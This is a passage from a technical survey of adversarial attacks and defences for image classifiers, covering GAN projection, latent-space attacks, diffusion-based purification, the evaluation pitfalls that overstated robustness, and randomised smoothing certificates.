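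The theorem bounds the distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label, whether or not that label is wrong. It therefore applies even to a perfect classifier, or to a person sorting pictures. If the nearest image with another label really does show another object, the change of label is not a mistake. The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues, by contrast, concerns errors, so it does not imply any weakness in a classifier that makes none.

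The theorem also does not establish that real photographs come from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions. A further result in the paper allows for an approximate generator by adding its error to the bound, but real images must still be close to the generator's outputs. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that if small changes cannot fool people, the theorem implies that natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space. The theorem also uses a norm to measure distance, and a change that is small in a norm may still be obvious to a person.

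The bound is also loose in practice. The table shows results for a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with 100-dimensional codes. Each value is the distance, as a percentage of the image's norm, within which a quarter of the generated images have a neighbour with a different label.

| Classifier | Nearest generated image | Nearest image of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% |
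| Wide ResNet with PGD adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% |
| Upper limit from the theorem | 10% | 10% |

For the ordinary Wide ResNet, the nearest label change on the generator's range was about 30 times as far away as the nearest one anywhere. By the inequality for projections, an exact projection would raise the change needed to relabel a quarter of the images from 0.020% of an image's length to between 0.30% and 0.59%. That is still less than 1%, but better than adversarial training achieved. This is probably the best case measured for a projection defence. It assumes a perfect search and images that the generator can reproduce exactly, and Defense-GAN has neither on CIFAR-10. The distances come from an attack, so the true ones may be shorter.

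### Protecting the classifier on and off the manifold

If weaknesses exist both on and off the manifold, a defender could train against both. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (NeurIPS 2020) tested this on its projected ImageNet photographs, 69,480 for training and 7,200 for testing, in ten broad categories. The generator was a StyleGAN, a type of GAN known for realistic images, and each projected photograph is exactly $G(w)$ for a known code $w$.

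Their method, Dual Manifold Adversarial Training (DMAT), adds two losses:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(G(w_i)+\delta),\, y_i\big) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty < \eta} L\big(f_\theta(G(w_i+\lambda)),\, y_i\big) \Big]$$

The first is ordinary adversarial training in pixel space. In the second, the attacker changes the code, so the altered image stays in the generator's range. After training, the classifier receives images without a projection.

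Adversarial training in only one space, pixel or latent, did not stop attacks in the other. This is what one would expect if pixel attacks mostly leave the image manifold, because the two kinds of training would then cover largely different directions.

*Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* reports that DMAT also helped against attacks that were not used in training. It improved accuracy by 10% over standard adversarial training against $L_2$ attacks and artificial fog, and it also helped against shifts in colour. The gains were similar on the original photographs, which are outside the generator's range. The researchers suggest that latent codes describe the content of an image, so latent-space training leads the classifier to use features that survive many kinds of change. Stutz and colleagues had earlier combined the two kinds of training on simpler images, which raised accuracy on clean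 images but reduced robustness to pixel attacks. DMAT largely avoided this loss of robustness.

*Manifold Projection for Adversarial Defense on Face Recognition*, by Zhou, Liang and Chen, instead changes the projection, replacing Defense-GAN's search with random sampling. The method shrinks a face to 32 by 32 pixels, uses a variational autoencoder to generate 1,000 random full-size versions of it, and keeps the one closest to the input. Under a latent-space attack, a system that checks whether two photographs show the same person recognised 64.4% of matching pairs with this defence and 8.0% without it. But the attack targeted the recognition system and did not account for the random sampling, and it visibly changed some of the faces.

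### Newer attacks through latent codes

Recent attacks search latent space without using gradients. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) evolves latent codes for a GAN that takes a class label. Like the one-pixel attack, the method needs only the classifier's probabilities. It combines and randomly alters the codes, then keeps those whose images most confuse the classifier. The better of two fitness functions rewards a small gap between the two highest probabilities and a low probability for the intended class.

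Of all the images generated during the searches, at most 35% of the 1.5 million MNIST digits and up to 75% of the CIFAR-10 images fooled the classifier. These percentages are not the share of searches that succeeded. The number of misclassified digits ranged from 1,698 for 9s to 108,399 for 3s. With the same number of evaluations, the method found 28% more misclassified digits than a simpler local search with restarts.

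Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could classify every generated image correctly, but they describe no experiment in which people tried to. In the tests by Song and colleagues, 11% to 13% of generated digits failed such a check. The fitness function may make these failures more common, because an image that really is halfway between a 3 and a 9 also produces two similar probabilities. The 35% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of true adversarial examples.

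Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, need even less information, since their attack sees only the predicted label. It encodes the original image $x_0$ as a code $z_s$, searches for a nearby code $z$, and submits

$$x' = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s)$$

The attack adds the difference between the two generated images, called the "chord", to the original photograph instead of submitting $G(z)$ itself. This keeps the fine detail that an autoencoder loses. To find a small change, the attack estimates the direction of the decision boundary from random nearby codes, then searches for the boundary along a semicircle in latent space.

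After 5,000 queries against an ImageNet ResNet-50, the attack's images had a structural similarity of 0.996 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Images from the pixel-space attack whose search method it borrows scored 0.824. When the attacker had to make the classifier output a particular wrong label, the attack's images scored 0.906, while those from the pixel-space attacks in the comparison scored at most 0.581.

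Khine and colleagues attribute part of the better results to a larger search space, because the set of all chords can have up to twice as many dimensions as the latent code. But that count applies only if both ends of the chord can vary. In an attack, the original image fixes $z_s$, so the possible changes have no more dimensions than the code. The better results more likely come from keeping the original detail and searching in useful directions.

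Since $x_0$ is a real photograph, the altered image usually lies outside the generator's range, so the attack does not test whether the range contains adversarial examples. The change could still survive a projection defence. In the two-pixel example, the only chords brighten or darken both pixels equally, and the projection preserves exactly those changes. A real generator's range is curved, and the defender's generator may differ from the attacker's, so less of the change would survive. Khine and colleagues report success against adversarially trained networks but no test against a projection.

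## Larger images: StyleGAN and diffusion models as purifiers

Projection onto a generator's range worked best on handwritten digits, because digits vary in only a few ways and a small GAN can generate almost all of them. Photographs vary much more, and GANs tend to fail to generate some kinds of image when the training set is varied. Finding the latent code for a given photograph is also slow and inexact. Researchers therefore tried larger GANs such as StyleGAN, and since 2022 they have mostly used diffusion models, which don't need a latent code.

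### Why projection was hard to extend

A GAN's discriminator penalises generated images that look fake, but it does little to make the generator produce every kind of real image. The tendency to leave some kinds out is called mode collapse. For example, a generator trained on many classes might rarely produce a truck seen from behind. The closest image it can generate to such a photograph could then show a car, and the classifier would mislabel the photograph even without an attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022) lists mode collapse among the usual explanations for why purification had lagged behind adversarial training.

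Even if the generator can produce a good match, the defence still has to find it. Defense-GAN's search was already slow on digits, and a larger generator makes every step slower. On CIFAR-10, a standard classifier failed to recognise most of Defense-GAN's reconstructions.

### StyleGAN on faces

Faces are an easier case than general photographs, because they share a layout and StyleGAN generates them convincingly. Nie and colleagues used StyleGAN2 to purify images from CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of CelebA. They found the latent code by optimising for 500 steps to make the generated face perceptually similar to the input, by using an encoder, or by starting from the encoder's output and then optimising it for 500 steps. They also tested DiffPure, their own diffusion-based method, and NVAE, a large variational autoencoder.

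They attacked two classifiers, one for glasses and one for smiles, using BPDA with EOT and an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255. The table gives the accuracy of each, with DiffPure at the higher of two noise levels:

| Purifier | Glasses, clean | Glasses, attacked | Smiles, clean | Smiles, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 99.43% | 0.00% | 93.55% | 0.00% |
| StyleGAN2, optimisation | 97.76% | 10.80% | 93.49% | 3.41% |
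| StyleGAN2, encoder and optimisation | 99.37% | 26.37% | 93.68% | 0.78% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder | 93.95% | 75.00% | 90.55% | 40.40% |
| DiffPure | 93.77% | 90.63% | 87.62% | 59.12% |

The purifiers with the highest accuracy on clean faces had the lowest accuracy under attack. Optimising the latent code produced by the encoder improved accuracy on clean faces but cut accuracy under attack from 75.00% to 26.37% for glasses and from 40.40% to 0.78% for smiles. Defense-GAN had a milder version of this problem on digits, where a long search began to reproduce the adversarial noise. StyleGAN2 can reproduce the noise more closely because these methods use an extended latent code, which gives each layer of the generator its own vector.

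The attack itself may account for part of the pattern. BPDA's identity approximation works better against purifiers that copy the input closely. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images, and gave this as the reason BPDA works poorly on them.

The 75.00% for the encoder is also doubtful. An encoder followed by a generator repairs an image in a single pass, so an attacker could compute its exact gradient, as Carlini and Wagner did with APE-GAN, but the comparison includes no such attack. The results show that StyleGAN purifiers that use optimisation fail badly on faces, but not how much better diffusion models are.

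### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise. During training, it learns to predict Gaussian noise of varying strength that has been added to clean images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. It has no discriminator, and every training image contributes directly to the loss, so it is less likely than a GAN to ignore some kinds of image.

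DiffPure starts from the incoming image $x_a$ instead of pure noise. It first adds noise up to a chosen level $t^*$ in one step:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 at $t = 0$ to nearly 0 at $t = 1$. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's change while leaving enough of the picture for the model to restore.

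For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used $t^* = 0.1$, or 100 of the model's 1,000 steps. At this level, $\alpha$ is about 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the usual scale for diffusion models, where pixels run from −1 to 1. An attack with a budget of 8/255 moves each pixel value by at most 0.06 on this scale, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

Over the whole image, however, the noise mostly cancels out in any given direction, while the perturbation adds up. A perturbation that uses its full budget on all 3,072 values has a length of about 3.3 after scaling by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, but the noise typically moves the image by only 0.32 in the perturbation's direction. The noise alone therefore does not hide the perturbation, so the denoising has to remove most of it.

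Nie and colleagues proved that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of clean and adversarial images falls steadily as noise increases, but not that the distributions are nearly the same at $t^* = 0.1$. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that the remaining difference limits DiffPure. They instead train the diffusion model on noisy adversarial images, so that it learns to remove both the noise and the perturbation.

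### The choice of noise level

More noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. A formula for normally distributed data, which follows from a worked example by Nie and colleagues, shows how the two are connected. If clean images have variance $v$ in some direction, the share of a change in that direction that survives purification is, on average,

$$\frac{\alpha v}{1-\alpha+\alpha v}$$

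Suppose images have two pixels that are nearly always equally bright. The variance is $v = 1$ in the direction of overall brightness and $v = 0.01$ in the direction of the difference between the pixels. With $\alpha = 0.9$, purification keeps 90% of a change in overall brightness and 8% of a change in the difference. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it keeps 50% and 1%.

An exact projection onto the images with equal pixels would keep 100% and 0%. Diffusion purification is thus a softer version of projection: it suppresses changes more strongly in directions where clean images vary less. Unlike Defense-GAN, it doesn't confine its output to a thin set of images or search for the nearest one. Its output is also random, because it draws new noise every time. But like projection, it largely preserves changes that resemble natural variation.

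Nie and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound grows with $t^*$ and is smallest at $t^* = 0$, where the defence does nothing, so it limits the damage from the noise but does not show that purification helps. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as $t^*$ rose, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell.

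### DiffPure's original results

For their main tests, Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled as a standard test. It consists of two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, the FAB attack, and a black-box search called Square. RobustBench, a public ranking, uses AutoAttack to compare defences.

On 512 CIFAR-10 images, at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, DiffPure reached 70.64% robust accuracy, compared with 65.24% for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, it reached 40.93%, compared with 37.89%.

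DiffPure's advantage over adversarially trained networks was larger for attacks not used in their training. A CIFAR-10 network trained against $L_\infty$ attacks was 19.2% accurate under $L_2$ attacks with a budget of 1 and 4.8% accurate under small spatial distortions. DiffPure was 70.9% and 55.0% accurate, respectively.

These results depended on the adjoint method, an unusual way of computing gradients. Nie and colleagues used it because ordinary backpropagation stores intermediate results from every denoising step, which takes too much memory. The adjoint method obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs a constant amount of memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists memory use, vanishing or exploding gradients, and randomness as the reasons existing attack frameworks had failed against diffusion purifiers.

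### How later tests lowered the figures

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the adjoint method with a "surrogate process", which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, longer steps so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker uses the surrogate only to find the adversarial image, then submits that image to the real defence. Li and colleagues instead differentiated through the full process, saving memory by storing only some of the intermediate results and recomputing the rest.

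The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in successive tests, all at 8/255 and on 512 images. Both classifiers are wide residual networks.

| Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT (Nie and colleagues) | Identity | 81.40% | – |
| AutoAttack (Nie and colleagues) | Adjoint method | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| AutoAttack (Lee and Kim) | Surrogate process | 63.60% | 66.06% |
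| PGD with EOT (Lee and Kim) | Surrogate process | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| PGD with EOT (Li and colleagues) | Full process | – | 45.83% |

Most of the drop came from the surrogate process's better gradients. When Lee and Kim ran PGD with EOT using the adjoint method, the smaller classifier kept 74.38% accuracy, 27.5 points more than with the surrogate process. The adjoint method gives the exact gradient in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. The defence had not changed, so the earlier figures had overstated its robustness.

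Lee and Kim's tests of GDMP, a related defence, show that a weak attack can also hide a bad design choice. GDMP guides the denoising to keep the result similar to the incoming image. With one measure of similarity, this guidance raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75%. Under BPDA it seemed nearly harmless, with robust accuracy at 74.02%, compared with 75.23% without guidance. With the surrogate gradient, robust accuracy was 6.88% with guidance and 38.44% without it, because the guidance pulled the result back towards the attacker's image.

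### Why AutoAttack can mislead

The choice of attack also affects measured accuracy. With the same surrogate gradient, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 46.84% under PGD with EOT. AutoAttack is usually the stronger test for adversarially trained networks, one of which scored 66.01% under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack in Lee and Kim's comparison.

AutoAttack's standard version is for defences that always give the same answer for the same image. Its versions of PGD shorten their steps when the loss stops improving. If the defence is random, the loss also varies randomly, so the attack may shorten its steps too soon or keep an image whose loss was high only by chance. This is a likely explanation, though Lee and Kim do not test it. Another version of AutoAttack, for random defences, averages over several runs. Nie and colleagues ran both versions and reported the lower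 accuracy, but they still relied on the adjoint method.

Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT, using full gradients where memory allows and the surrogate process otherwise. Li and colleagues used 200 PGD steps and averaged the gradient over 20 random runs at each step. This takes 4,000 gradient computations per image, each through about 100 denoising steps, or about 205 million denoising steps for 512 images. This amount of computation explains why researchers test purifiers on so few images. Doubling the number of PGD steps or the number of runs made practically no difference, with accuracies of 45.64% and 46.16%, which suggests that the attack was already close to its full strength.

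### How much protection comes from randomness

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions the concern that randomness masks gradients and makes diffusion purifiers look more robust than they are. One way to measure how much randomness contributes to their robustness is to give the attacker the random numbers the purifier uses. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes this test and concludes that diffusion purifiers mainly evade the attacker's chosen direction and cannot remove the perturbation.

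*PurSAMERE*, a later paper by Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), reports the results of this test on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 16.8% for a purifier that adds fresh noise during denoising and 4.98% for one that does not. Nie and colleagues had already seen signs of this when they made DiffPure's denoising deterministic and its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%.

A real attacker would not normally know the random numbers, since the defender can draw new ones for every image, so the 16.8% is not an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use. Hidden randomness can be a legitimate part of a defence, like a secret key, but it protects less if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If an image fools the classifier in 60% of random runs, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed about 99% of the time.

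Some perturbations also survive the noise. *TARO* (2026) reports tests with DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis and others introduced in 2025. DiffBreak makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which resemble natural variation more than pixel noise does. It reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, even when the attack had to average over random runs. This fits the formula above, since purification keeps most of a change in directions where clean images vary a lot. But DiffBreak limits perceptual difference rather than the size of the change under a norm, so the 0.0% is not comparable with the 45.83% at 8/255.

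### NADD: more noise, but a pull towards the input

In 2026, several groups proposed new purifiers and tested them with PGD and EOT. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds much more noise than DiffPure. To avoid losing the picture, it pulls each early denoising step towards the incoming image plus a random vector whose length lies between two limits. The pull weakens as the noise falls and stops before denoising ends.

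The random vector is meant to keep the result from copying the attacker's change, but it can hardly do so alone. Limiting its length to between 0.4 and 1.0 worked best, while a CIFAR-10 perturbation of 8/255 can have a length of 1.74. A random vector in 3,072 dimensions is also nearly perpendicular to the perturbation, so the target still contains almost all of it. Stopping the pull early matters more. Robust accuracy was close to zero when Nguyen and colleagues let it continue to the end.

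On 512 CIFAR-10 images, with the smaller classifier and a budget of 8/255, NADD reached 59.52% accuracy under PGD with EOT and 71.09% under AutoAttack. It needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, so the attack could use full gradients. NADD took 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 46.98 seconds for its main rival, an improved version of DiffPure by Lee and Kim that purifies each image eight times.

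Nguyen and colleagues also claim a record of 44.23% on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, 2.08 points above Lee and Kim's method. This lead amounts to about 11 of the 512 test images, so it could be due to chance. They attribute all the results in their table to AutoAttack, but the figures for DiffPure and Lee and Kim's method match those that Lee and Kim obtained with PGD and EOT. If NADD's figure comes from AutoAttack, NADD was probably tested against a weaker attack than the other two methods.

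### AMRM-Pure: repairing the relations between patches

Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, use a model that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the others. Adversarial changes disturb the model's sense of which patches belong together and make its reconstructions worse. The defence therefore adjusts the incoming image to reduce the reconstruction error $L_{\text{rec}}$:

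$$x^{s} = \mathrm{Clip}\Big(x^{s-1} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{rec}}(x^{s-1})\big)\Big)$$

This is PGD used for defence, with $\lambda$ as the step size and clipping to limit the total change. The best version uses a diffusion model for the reconstruction and fine-tunes it with a classification loss. On 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, its accuracy was 62.13% under PGD with 200 steps and 20 random runs, and 75.83% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy on clean images was 93.11%.

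Dou and colleagues computed exact gradients for these attacks, but these are of limited use because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. Apart from the clipping, the exact derivative of each step is therefore the identity, so an attack with "full gradients" amounts to BPDA. This may still work fairly well, because the defence, like PixelDefend, changes each pixel only slightly. An attacker might do better by replacing the sign with a smooth function, but Dou and colleagues' main results do not include such an attack.

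### PurSAMERE: a purifier without randomness

Hoang and colleagues avoid randomness altogether, so that an attacker who knows everything about the defence gains nothing further from knowing its random numbers. Their method also adjusts the image to reduce an error. It adds noise $\Xi$ of size $\sigma$, asks a trained model $s$ to predict the noise, and measures how wrong the prediction is on average:

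$$R(x;\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\Xi}\Big[\big\|\Xi + \sigma\, s(x+\sigma\Xi;\sigma)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The error tends to be lower for images that are typical of the training data. The program searches for a nearby image with a low error, passing through 232 noise levels from large to small. It uses four noise samples at each level, fixed in advance, which makes the result deterministic. At every step it computes the gradient at a slightly worse neighbouring image to steer the search away from narrow minima, which may be artefacts of the model.

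The table gives accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set under attacks of size 8/255, for different limits on how much the purifier may change the image. The unaware attacker ran 20 steps of PGD on the classifier alone, and the aware attacker ran 20 steps of BPDA on the whole defence.

| Maximum $L_2$ movement | Clean images | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
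| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

A test with only the unaware attacker would have ranked the three settings in the wrong order and overestimated robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Such a test can still serve as a basic check of whether a purifier disrupts ordinary perturbations and leaves clean images usable.

The results for the aware attacker are not conclusive either. Hoang and colleagues used only BPDA with the identity, the method that had overstated DiffPure's accuracy by more than 30 points. The purifier can move an image by a distance of up to 3, compared with at most 1.74 for the attacker, so the identity could be a poor approximation of the purifier. The rise from 48.17% to 69.08% might be because a wider search protects better, but it might equally be because BPDA becomes less accurate as the purifier moves the image further.

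With 200 steps of BPDA on 1,000 images, PurSAMERE's accuracy at the widest setting was 67.9%. Hoang and colleagues compare this with 42.2% for DiffPure and 47.7% for Li and colleagues' method. They label both figures as BPDA results but took them from Li and colleagues, who used full gradients. Under BPDA with EOT, DiffPure scored about 81%. The comparison therefore does not show that PurSAMERE is more robust, and PurSAMERE still has not been tested with better gradients.

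### Comparison with adversarial training

Purifiers score higher than adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack, but most of this lead disappears under PGD with EOT. The table compares CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for classifiers of the same design. The adversarially trained networks are from Gowal and others (2021) and Wang and others (2023), which both used additional training images.

| Defence | Clean images | AutoAttack | PGD, with EOT for purifiers |
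|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 63.60% | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.16% | 70.47% | 55.82% |
| NADD | 90.22% | 71.09% | 59.52% |
| AMRM-Pure, best version | 93.11% | 75.83% | 62.13% |
| Adversarial training, 2021 | 87.51% | 63.38% | 66.01% |
| Adversarial training, 2023 | 91.12% | 63.35% | – |

The fairest comparison uses the strongest attack on each defence. AMRM-Pure, at 62.13%, is then about level with the two adversarially trained networks at 63.4%, since chance alone could move a result on 512 images by about four points. It is further behind the 2023 network on two other datasets, where its lowest accuracy was 29.91% compared with 35.65% on CIFAR-100, and 55.90% compared with 61.85% on house numbers.

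These comparisons probably favour the purifiers, because they include no adversarially trained network newer than 2023. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained networks compared with NADD date from 2019 to 2021, so its reported advantage over them is little evidence that it would beat the current leaders on RobustBench.

Under strong attacks, diffusion purifiers still have the advantage of not being tied to a particular norm, whereas adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. In figures that Hoang and colleagues took from Li and colleagues, DiffPure kept 60.8% accuracy under $L_2$ attacks with a budget of 1. In Nie and colleagues' comparison, the network trained against $L_\infty$ attacks kept 19.2% at the same budget. The classifiers differ, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

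Combining diffusion purification with adversarial training does not reliably help. Nie and colleagues reported that it improved accuracy under AutoAttack, but when Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier and attacked the combination with PGD and EOT, accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24%. The purifier probably shifted the images away from those the classifier was trained on.

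### Randomised smoothing: a guarantee instead of a test

All the accuracies above are only upper bounds. With randomised smoothing, the defender can prove some robustness instead. The defender makes many noisy copies of the incoming image, classifies each one, and returns the most common label. An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so the defender first denoises each copy, for example with a diffusion model. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Carlini and others proposed using diffusion models this way at about the same time as DiffPure appeared.

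Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the most common label comes up with probability $p_A$, which is more than one half. Then no change with an $L_2$ length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the certified radius is 0.64. With $p_A = 0.99$ it is 1.16.

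The proof uses the worst possible classifier with the same $p_A$, which divides pixel space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. A change of length $\|\delta\|$ lowers the probability of the label from $p_A$ to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is less than $R$. For any other classifier with the same $p_A$, the probability falls by less. The result is closely related to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality in Fawzi and colleagues' proof.

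The proof treats the denoiser and the classifier as one function and assumes nothing about either. A bad denoiser lowers $p_A$ and so shrinks the radius, but the guarantee still holds. It also holds whatever gradients the attacker can compute. DiffPure also adds noise and removes it, but it has no certificate of this kind because it classifies a single noisy copy and takes no vote.

The guarantee covers $L_2$ changes well but $L_\infty$ changes poorly, especially in large images. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an $L_2$ length of 1.74, while changing every value in a 256-by-256 colour image by 4/255 produces one of about 7. Certifying the classifier against the second change would require so much noise that little of the picture would remain.

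The defender also has to estimate $p_A$ from a limited number of copies. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same label, the defender can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to $2.46\,\sigma$. With 100,000 copies, the limit is $3.81\,\sigma$. Li and colleagues regard this sampling as a serious obstacle to practical use.

Nguyen and colleagues found that DiffPure took 4.13 seconds to run 100 denoising steps on an ImageNet image, or about 0.04 seconds per step. At that rate, purifying 1,000 copies of an image with one step each would take roughly 41 seconds, and 100,000 copies would take roughly 69 minutes, though processing many copies at once could reduce this. With all 100 steps for each copy, 100,000 copies would take nearly five days.
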